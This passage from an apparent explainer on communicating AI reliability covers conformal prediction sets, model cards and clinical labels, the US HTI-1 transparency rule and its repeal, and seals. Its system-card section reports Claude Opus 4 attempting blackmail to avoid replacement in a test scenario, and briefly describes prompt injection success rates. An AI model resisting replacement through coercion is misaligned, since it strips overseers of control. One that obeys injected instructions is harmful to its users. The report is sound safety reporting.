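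Hiding the setting therefore persuaded few people to share, and telling them that only about 2 of their 200 answers would change put few off. Few participants were unwilling to share at first, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a vague text would mislead someone worried about privacy. Nanayakkara and colleagues described a manager who might retaliate, which concerned more than three quarters of their participants. That may be why ε mattered in their study, although the difference could also come from asking about an imaginary decision.

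Many participants misunderstood the guarantee. About 59% knew that a thief who stole the data couldn't be certain which websites they had visited. Only 29% in one survey and 39% in another knew that the researchers couldn't be certain either.

### What carries over to safety claims

Developers of other systems can copy the most successful parts of these explanations. They can give the odds for each choice the reader has, such as the risk of injury on a five-mile trip by robotaxi and on the same trip with a human driver. They can also list what could still go wrong and for whom, and test whether people understand the explanation instead of counting how many accept the product.

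Probabilities may be harder to supply for diagnostic software than for differential privacy. Engineers choose the noise in differential privacy, so they can calculate the odds exactly, but they have to estimate how often diagnostic software fails, and that rate may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. Doctors also see some of the software's mistakes and can adjust how much they rely on it. An explanation that would change a single decision about sharing data may therefore have little effect on a doctor who has already used the software for many diagnoses.

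Differential privacy protects every person in the database, including the most unusual, whereas most guarantees about an AI system's accuracy, such as those from conformal prediction, hold only on average.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

Suppose developers have software that gives each possible diagnosis for a photograph of someone's skin a score between 0 and 1. They want it to produce a list that contains the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. (The software and its numbers are made up.)

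1. They collect 99 photographs with known diagnoses that they did not use to train the software.
2. For each photograph they calculate a misfit, which is 1 minus the software's score for the true diagnosis.
3. They sort the 99 misfits and take the 90th lowest as a threshold. Here it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, the software lists every diagnosis with a misfit of 0.85 or less, meaning a score of at least 0.15. If eczema scores 0.60, psoriasis 0.25, melanoma 0.10 and ringworm 0.05, the list is eczema and psoriasis.

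The proof is short. Assume that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, which means that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The misfit of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list. (Ties can only make this more likely.)

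The share of cases in which the list contains the truth is its coverage. If *C*(*X*) is the list for case *X*, *Y* is the true answer and α is the accepted error rate, the guarantee is

Pr[*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)] ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't assume that the software is good. Poor software can have the same coverage as excellent software if it produces longer lists, so a buyer comparing two products should also ask for the average list length.

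### Ninety per cent of which patients

Coverage of 90% is an average, and coverage can be much lower for some patients than for others. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the list includes the true diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, it does so for 855 + 45 = 900 patients overall. The developers can truthfully advertise 90% coverage, even though the list omits the true diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients with rare conditions.

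*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines how such gaps affect decisions, using simulated users and photographs of species, many of them rare. One simulated user is an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and otherwise gets it wrong, so the expert's accuracy on each species equals the coverage for that species. In the skin example, an equally skilled doctor who never looked beyond the list would diagnose only 45% of the rare conditions. One of the paper's methods raised accuracy on the worst-served species but slightly lowered it on the best-served ones.

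Developers can also set a separate threshold for each group they care about, such as children or patients with dark skin. They need enough photographs from every group, and the lists for some groups will get longer. But no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data, according to proofs cited in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

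The 90% is also an average over the sets of photographs that the developers might have collected. With only 99 photographs, the actual rate could easily be 87% or 93%. The typical deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photographs.

### Whether the sets improve decisions

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer equally often, and participants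 knew how often.

In all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who always saw three answers. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for the other group. They benefited most when the set contained a single answer. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when the researchers made the sets slightly longer without changing the model. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

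In two of the three tasks, however, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people using the sets. In the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time. In the object task, people with the sets beat the model overall but did worse than unaided people on several objects that the model often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets. The same pattern might occur in a hospital with rare diseases.

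Cresswell and colleagues also found that people chose an answer from the conformal set at a rate close to its coverage, for example 95% of the time when coverage was 94%. Their overall reliance was therefore about right, but this doesn't show that they rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer. Someone who ignored 5% of the sets at random would have the same rate, and most of the sets they ignored would contain the correct answer. Participants also saw the correct answer after every attempt, so they could learn how far to rely on the sets, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

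The experiment didn't include a group that saw only the model's single best answer. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included such a group in another large preregistered experiment. On easy images, people shown conformal sets were no more accurate than people shown a single answer or a fixed number of answers, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. A guarantee calibrated on ordinary images doesn't cover these unusual ones, so the sets may be most useful on images where their coverage is least certain.

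Another option is to make people choose from the set. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which this rule increased accuracy. It stops people from picking an answer that was excluded for good reason, but it also stops an expert who knows the right answer from giving it when the set leaves it out. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) mentions research on this trade-off between accuracy and harm to experts. Designers can also build sets to improve people's accuracy instead of aiming only for a coverage rate. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reports that one such method helped people more than standard conformal sets did.

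### What a doctor can infer from one set

A doctor who sees "eczema or psoriasis (90% coverage)" will probably conclude that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two. Hullman and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't support this conclusion, because it is an average over many patients. Among patients who get this particular list, the chance could be 99% or 60%. Even some researchers have described conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

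The list also doesn't show which of its diagnoses is more likely, so Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to use it. A doctor might decide on a diagnosis first and check whether it is on the list, or read the list first and consider nothing else. A cautious doctor might compare the worst outcome each action could have if any diagnosis on the list could be true, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Other researchers have proved this rule optimal for someone who knows only the list and wants to limit the worst case. A doctor following it would send a patient to a specialist whenever melanoma was on the list, but would disregard melanoma when it wasn't, even though the list may often miss rare conditions.

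A deeper difficulty is that the list's stated coverage may not apply when the doctor has extra knowledge to combine with it. If the doctor knows nothing that the software doesn't, statistical models usually make better predictions on their own, which fits the results of two of the three tasks in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment. The doctor is more useful when they know something extra, for instance that a mole has started to bleed. But the developers calculated the coverage without that fact, and coverage may be much lower for patients with bleeding moles.

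Hullman and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and people may benefit from a list even if they misinterpret it. But the argument does show that a doctor needs more than a coverage figure to decide what to do. Software can also show a confidence score for each diagnosis, which raises other problems.

### A checklist for probabilistic guarantees

An explanation of a probabilistic guarantee should state five things. The table gives them for the workplace survey at ε = 0.5 and for the skin software.

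| | Workplace survey | Skin software |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Your manager believes that you answered "no". | The list contains the patient's true condition. |
| The probability | 61 in 100 if you answer "no", and 39 in 100 if you stay out | At least 90 in 100 |
| Over which cases | All the reports the company might send, if your manager already knows how everyone else will answer | All patients together. In tests it was 95 in 100 for common conditions and 45 in 100 for rare ones. |
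| Under which assumptions | The company adds the promised noise, and your manager sees only one report. | New patients are like those in the 99 photographs. |
| What happens if they fail | Your manager could be much surer of your answer. | The list may leave out the true condition more often. The clinic compares lists with confirmed diagnoses every month and switches them off if coverage falls. |

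A doctor doesn't need the whole table on the screen. The software could show this message: "This list includes the right condition for about 90 in 100 patients, but for fewer than half of those with rare conditions. Do not rule out a condition just because it is missing from the list. We tested the list only on adults, so do not use it for children."

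## Writing labels, model cards and certificates

The warning about the skin software fits on a screen, but someone also has to record the facts behind it, such as which patients the developers tested the software on and how often its list left out a rare condition. Organisations use several kinds of document for this, which tend to fail in different ways.

| Document | What it carries | Main readers | Common failure |
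|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, test results by group, data, known limits | Developers and technical buyers | The developer leaves the limits blank |
| One-page label | Who the tool is for, how well it works, when not to use it | Clinicians and other users | Nobody opens it, or it goes out of date |
| System card | Safety tests of a large AI system | Researchers, journalists and regulators | The limits that matter to users are deep inside |
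| Regulator's clearance | Permission to sell a product for a stated use | Buyers | Buyers take it as proof that patients benefit |
| Certificate or seal | A statement that an outside body checked something | The public and buyers | Readers think the body checked more than it did |

### Model cards and one-page labels

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a document of a page or two, called a model card, with each trained model. The card has nine parts: details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, the measures used, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers give the results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. One of the paper's two sample cards covers software that detects smiles in photographs, and shows that its "smiling" labels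 were wrong much more often for older men than for anyone else.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer. They did not test whether readers understood the cards.

Developers often skip the parts of a model card that users most need. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

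Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, which covers what a model predicts, how well it performed and on which patients, how to use it, and when not to. The first label described Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital. The paper does not test whether clinicians understand the label. The Duke team reports in DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* that a US federal rule on health software cited the label several times, and that the team later updated the label to match the rule. Anyone may adapt the label, including for commercial use.

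A label's usefulness depends on its entries. The table below shows two ways to fill one in for the made-up lung software that missed more nodules on older scanners.

| Entry | Too vague | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "Supports radiologists in detecting nodules." | "A second check on CT scans of adults' lungs, after a radiologist has read the scan." |
| Results | "88% sensitivity." | "Missed 12 of 200 nodules on newer scanners and 36 of 200 on older ones. Radiologists working alone missed 24 of 200 on each." |
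| Not tested | "Performance may vary." | "Children. Scans without nodules, so we do not know how often the software marks healthy lungs." |
| Warning | "Always use clinical judgement." | "On older scanners, do not drop a suspicion because the software has not marked the spot." |
| Tested by | "Extensively validated." | "The maker, on scans from two hospitals. Nobody else has repeated the test." |
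| Version | (blank) | "Version 2.1, tested in March 2026. This label does not apply to later versions." |

Everything in the middle column is true, except perhaps "extensively", but it would not change what a radiologist does. The "not tested" entry also reveals a gap in the test. All 400 scans contained a nodule, so the test didn't measure how many healthy patients the software would send for needless follow-up. A developer who has to fill in that entry may notice the gap before a hospital does.

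### System cards

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models publish system cards, which report safety tests on a whole system and are far longer than the original model cards. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models it has since replaced, is about 120 pages long. A lay reader can struggle to find the main limits in a document of that length.

The card opens with an abstract that lists the kinds of test Anthropic ran and the level of safeguards it chose for each model, but not the test results. Readers have to reach the chapter on agents to learn how well Opus 4 resisted prompt injection, which could matter a great deal to ordinary users. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads. When Opus 4 was operating a computer with Anthropic's safeguards switched on, it resisted 89% of the test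 attacks, so about one in nine succeeded.

Journalists paid far more attention to Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in an invented scenario. The model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail that engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options. The finding is important to researchers, but few users will ever be able to act on it.

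A long card is useful to specialists who want to check the tests. For everyone else, the developer could add a front page listing the limits that should change what users do. For Opus 4, the page might have read: "If you let the model operate your computer, a web page can contain hidden instructions for it. About 11 in 100 of our test attacks succeeded, even with our protections on. Do not give it access to accounts you could not do without."

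### The American rule on predictive tools

The largest attempt to show users such documents took place in American hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals (HHS, 2023). In December 2023 ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that required certified software to make information about its predictive tools available to users.

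The rule defined a predictive tool broadly. C&M Health Law's *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert is one example. Developers had to supply 31 facts, called source attributes, for each such tool, but only 13 for tools based on published medical evidence.

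The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* sorts the 31 attributes into nine categories: details of the tool, its purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, steps to make it fair, external validation, performance, maintenance, and update schedule. Developers also had to identify and reduce risks throughout a tool's life, including those to safety, fairness and privacy.

These requirements took effect on 1 January 2025. ONC proposed removing them on 29 December 2025, in a package called HTI-5. It finalised the package on 26 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December.

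ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 requirements for certification. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removes 14, revises seven and keeps 39. ONC dropped many of its proposed removals after public comment, but it went ahead with the one that affects predictive tools. Developers will no longer have to display these tools' source attributes, keep the attributes up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

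### ONC's reasons

The California Department of Justice (2026) objected to the proposal in a letter that sets out ONC's main reasons for it. ONC argued that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the source attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies did not have to meet the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

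The proposal said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" one source attribute. ONC also said it knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped healthcare organisations evaluate or use AI.

This absence of evidence is weaker than evidence that nobody used the attributes. The requirement was less than a year old, so few researchers could have studied its effects and published the results. ONC could have asked developers for counts from their software to find out whether users opened the attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the reasons in the final rule, including that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. That claim is stronger than the proposal's because it describes what clinicians did, not only what had been published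 about it.

It is also quite plausible. The Dutch clinicians who asked for information about training data expected their colleagues to skip disclaimers, and a doctor on a night shift has little time to read 31 entries about an alert. But some clinicians may not have been able to open them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers. The leaflet also explained that each customer organisation decides who gets access, where and when. If a hospital never gave its nurses access, a count of zero openings by nurses would not show whether they would find the information useful.

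ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is also partly justified. A hospital could buy two similar sepsis alerts, one from the developer of its certified records software and one from an uncertified company, and only the first would have come with the 31 attributes. That is a reason to treat the two alike. ONC could also have done this by seeking wider disclosure, although its certification programme gives it no power over uncertified companies.

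HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic reports that this is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The $1.55 billion covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show how much developers will save from removing the source attributes alone.

### Whether hospital committees were the real readers

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers, because the people who needed the source attributes were the teams who buy AI tools, approve them and monitor their safety. Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, makes the same argument in the essay in *The Regulatory Review*, writing that the requirement was never meant primarily for individual clinicians.

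That is hard to reconcile with what the government said at the time. HHS announced in 2023 that the rule would let "clinical users" see a consistent set of information, and ONC addressed clinicians directly in its leaflet. The argument about who benefits may still be right even if the history is wrong. The number of times a document is opened is a poor measure of its usefulness if a committee needs to read it only once. If one member of the hospital's AI committee reads that the lung software misses more nodules on older scanners, the committee can switch it off for Scanner 3, and that single opening would affect every patient scanned there.

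ONC's statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and critics have offered little to contradict it, but the argument would be stronger with evidence that committees used the attributes. The best example is in a handbook on AI governance in hospitals. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool, and reports that several academic medical centres adopted the model card format for their own tools. A requirement in a handbook doesn't show that anyone rejected a tool or restricted its use because of what they read.

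In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built it, and reported that vendors often kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this made the results fairer.

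The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency important. The respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems. The coalition has introduced its own model cards at 36 health systems. All this suggests that hospitals want the information and struggle to get it. It doesn't establish that the 31 attributes solved the problem, and the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to provide them.

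California's legal argument describes a more concrete use for these disclosures. A federal rule against discrimination requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input. HTI-1 required developers to identify such inputs. Without that information, a hospital has to ask each vendor for it, and the vendor may refuse.

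### An entry that could have exposed a problem

One of California's examples shows what a committee might learn from a well-written entry. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and a 2019 study in *Science* found that it was much less likely to choose Black patients than white patients with similar needs. The developers had used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of equally ill white patients.

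An accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem, because an algorithm can predict costs very well and still be a poor measure of need. Removing race from the data would not have fixed it either. If the label had included the sentence "This tool predicts healthcare costs, which we use as a measure of need," a committee could have asked which patients have lower costs than their illness would suggest, but the label would not have helped if nobody thought to ask.

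The entry must also be true. In its letter, California cites a healthcare AI developer that settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over false claims about its products. California argues that ONC should have improved weak or misleading cards instead of dropping the requirement. Craige proposes publishing the attributes in a machine-readable form, with a record of each version, so that hospitals could check them continuously. This would suit committees better than a page in the records software, but it would not correct false entries.

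### What hospitals can do instead

After 28 December, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring the vendor to supply them again with every update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less. If hospitals negotiate separately, they may also get answers in different formats, which makes products harder to compare.

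Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff override an alert or reverse a decision. A developer can't put these facts on a label in advance because they depend on how each hospital's staff use the software.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may not have been wrong that often, since software can be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. But the two percentages show how much the human review matters, and a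 label written before the pilot began could not have included them.

The companies that supply the AI also earn part of their fee from the savings when Medicare refuses a treatment. Nonalgorithmic points out that the source attributes were meant to reveal such facts, since they included who had paid for a tool. Readers who know that the supplier gains from refusals have good reason to examine those refusals more closely.

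### Labels under FDA and European rules

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that a device's label explain that the device uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performs, and what its known limits are. The draft includes a sample model card and advice on testing whether users can find and understand the information. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this draft applies only to software that counts as a medical device. Craige notes that many decision-support tools, models that hospitals build themselves and AI assistants fall outside that category.

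Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. High-risk AI systems must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that the deployer can understand. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital, so the instructions are meant for much the same readers that ONC's critics had in mind. They must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

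A developer can be both concise and complete by putting the main warnings on the first page and the full test results in an appendix. A hospital would have to turn the first page into instructions for its own staff, because Article 13 does not require the developer to write separately for radiologists or patients.

The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

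### What clearance leaves out

A hospital that can no longer rely on a label may look for FDA clearance instead. To get clearance by the most common route, a manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer doesn't need a trial showing that patients do better when doctors use the device.

Few manufacturers seem to have run such trials. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a register of clinical trials and a database of medical research for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

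| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted from a trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

The search may have missed some trials, for example those registered under a different device name. Not every device needs a trial of this kind. Software that makes a scan less grainy could be useful without measurably affecting deaths. A device without a trial may still help patients, but nobody has tested whether it does.

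The three devices matter more for how people interpret clearance. A patient who hears that a sepsis alert is "FDA-cleared" may assume that it saves lives. But the alert could detect sepsis accurately without saving anyone if nurses already recognise the same patients or have no time to respond. Craige adds, citing a 2025 analysis, that most of the public summaries behind FDA clearances lack details of the study design, the number of patients and their demographic make-up. Buyers therefore often can't tell from the summary whether the tests included patients like theirs.

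A hospital could tell patients: "The FDA has cleared this software for sale. Tests showed how often it detects sepsis. Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better when we use it."

### Whether seals change trust

Certificates and seals reduce the evidence even further, to a mark that people can take in at a glance. In the experiment with automated investment advisers, a certificate had almost no effect on trust. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether seals work.

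*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study of seals for AI systems, found that the seals generally did not change how much participants trusted a system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution, which fits the British focus groups, where people cared a lot about who had done the checking. The rise could also mean that some people trust both institutions and AI more readily. Participants wanted verification most, although they understood seals for it least well.

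Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others who were representative of the population. A certification label increased both trust and willingness to use AI, and the effect was larger when more was at stake. The interviews suggested, however, that a label could reduce people's worries about privacy and data protection more easily than their worries about how well the AI performs.

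The two studies used different labels and scenarios, so their disagreement is not very surprising. Neither can show whether seals improve calibration, because participants judged descriptions of AI systems and had no way to find out how reliable the systems were. A label that increases trust in every system carrying it is good only if the certifier has withheld it from bad systems.

Another possible explanation is that a seal helps only when trust is below the level a person needs to act. Someone who already trusts a famous brand enough to buy from it would gain nothing from a seal. Evidence from online shopping fits this idea. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) found that a seal made shoppers more likely to complete a purchase, and that it helped small retailers and new customers most. The idea does not easily explain the investment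 experiment, though, because trust in the uncertified adviser was only moderate and a certificate could still have raised it considerably.

If the idea is right, seals most influence the people who know least about the seller, who are also the least able to tell whether the seller deserves the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) compared websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, so the seal was easy to get, and dishonest companies had the most to gain from it.

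### The expectation gap

Even an honest certifier can mislead people if they think the seal covers more than it does. Auditors call this an expectation gap. Houston and Taylor (1999) found one in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances*, a study of a seal that accountants awarded to online shops. The accountants checked business practices, such as whether a shop handled orders as promised and protected customers' information. But shoppers also took the seal as a promise about product quality, which the accountants had not examined.

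ONC's certificate could create a similar gap in hospitals. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) describes it as a sign that technology is secure and functional, and the California Department of Justice calls it a marker of trustworthiness that helps products to spread. While HTI-1 was in force, the certificate meant that a developer had disclosed facts about its predictive tools, but not that the tools worked well. From 28 December, certification will no longer require that disclosure, and a buyer who remembers the old rule may not realise that the sepsis alert in certified software can come without an explanation.

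A certifier can narrow the gap by printing a sentence or two beside the seal saying what it checked, when, and what it left out. As with proofs, the most useful omission to mention is whatever readers are likely to assume was checked. For the lung software, the text might read, "In March 2026 an independent laboratory checked that this software keeps patients' scans private. It did not check how many nodules the software misses."

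## Describing reliability and limits before people use a system

People usually see labels and seals before they use a system. These are part of onboarding, which is everything people hear and see about a system before they start, from a training session to the product's name. Once they start, they also have their own experience of the system. How much the first description still matters then depends a good deal on how often the system visibly fails.

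### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Each of 1,994 online workers in the United States read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, the worker saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some workers had read that the model was right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, the workers saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

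Before that screen, workers who expected 90% or 95% accuracy switched to the model's answer more often than other workers. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After the screen, it explained only 1.4%, still more than chance would plausibly produce.

Workers in every group agreed with the model more often after the screen, even those who had read "95%" and had just learned that the real score was 80%. Yin and colleagues' best explanation is that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 3.4% of the workers had done as well as the model in the first half, so most had good reason to follow it more. The doctors in the two hospitals needed this comparison, and these workers seem to have made it unprompted once they had both scores.

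In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. People who had read "90%" still followed the model more than those who had read "60%" when they saw the perfect score, but not when they saw 55%. The difference reappeared in a third experiment that compared stated figures of 50% and 90%, so a stated figure may still influence people after they see the model perform badly.

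In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task with 1,224 people and measured both influences. After the feedback screen, people who had seen the model score 95% switched to its answers much more often than people who had seen it score 55%, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. The difference between people who had read "90%" and people who had read "60%" was 0.19 standard deviations. The observed scores were slightly further apart than the stated ones (40 points compared with 30), but that is too little to explain a fourfold difference in effect. As in the earlier study, a high stated figure had more effect when the observed score was also high.

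Giving so much weight to 20 cases is risky. A model that is right 70% of the time will get at least 16 of 20 cases right in about a quarter of trials, and one that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about an eighth. Someone who has seen a score of 16 out of 20 can't tell which of the two they have. Both papers warn about this, and Yin and colleagues want designers to explain how uncertain a score from a few cases is, so that people don't lose trust in a good model after an unlucky start.

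Explaining a system's stated accuracy more clearly may not improve how people rely on it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made an accuracy figure easier to understand, but people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer tool

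An introduction to an AI system can include more than an accuracy figure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared five introductions to a system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. The 418 participants were UK adults without medical training. All five introductions gave the system's overall accuracy, explained how its display worked, and taught a simple rule for spotting melanoma. They differed only in their examples.

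| Group | Examples in the introduction |
|---|---|
| No examples | None |
| Good | Two predictions that the AI was confident about |
| Bad | Two predictions that the AI was unsure about |
| Both | One of each |
| Limits | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result for the same patch of skin |

Each participant then judged 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five sets of cases, which had different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. For each case, participants saw the photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. They rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was, but never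 learned the correct diagnoses. The 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

Good and bad examples made no detectable difference. Only the introduction that disclosed limits had a detectable effect on trust, and people who received it trusted the predictions more. Their average rating was 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group without examples. Ventura and colleagues also compared the two groups' calibration against six measures of the AI's performance, and found differences on only three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference between the groups disappeared once the analysis accounted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

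The demonstration may not have caused even this effect. The limits group saw two examples as well as the demonstration, while the group without examples saw neither. To isolate the demonstration, the limits group has to be compared with the group that saw both kinds of example, and those two groups did not differ significantly. Learning more about the display may have been enough to raise people's trust in the predictions. The "bad" examples were also fairly mild. They showed uncertain predictions, but the error most likely to harm a patient is a confident prediction that a melanoma is harmless.

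The cases people happened to get seemed to matter far more than the introduction. On average across the benchmarks, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust from case to case, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of the AI's work had the most influence.

That conclusion needs some caution, because part of the 31% follows from how they measured calibration, which was as the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that person's cases. Suppose the AI gets 11 of 15 cases right in one set (73%) and 8 of 15 in another (53%). A participant who pays no attention and rates every prediction at 70 would be 3 points out with the first set and 17 with the second. The set of cases would then explain much of the variation in calibration even if nobody had learned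 anything from it. In the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two were much closer than the headline comparison suggests.

There was no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. The statistical models meant to test this directly did not give reliable results, so a small improvement is possible. A large one would have been surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were wrong. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them. A person who can't recognise melanoma will learn little that way, and may come to trust an AI that shares their mistakes.

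People can misjudge a system's accuracy even when its errors are easy to see. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had marked human faces. Anyone could see when it had missed a face or marked something else. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but people's estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a system that sorted textbook passages by subject, people thought it was improving, although its accuracy had again stayed the same.

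### When failures are too rare to notice

The systems in these experiments failed often. A model that is right 80% of the time makes about four mistakes in 20 cases, which is enough to correct a very wrong expectation. Many safety-critical systems fail far less often, so their users may not see a failure for years.

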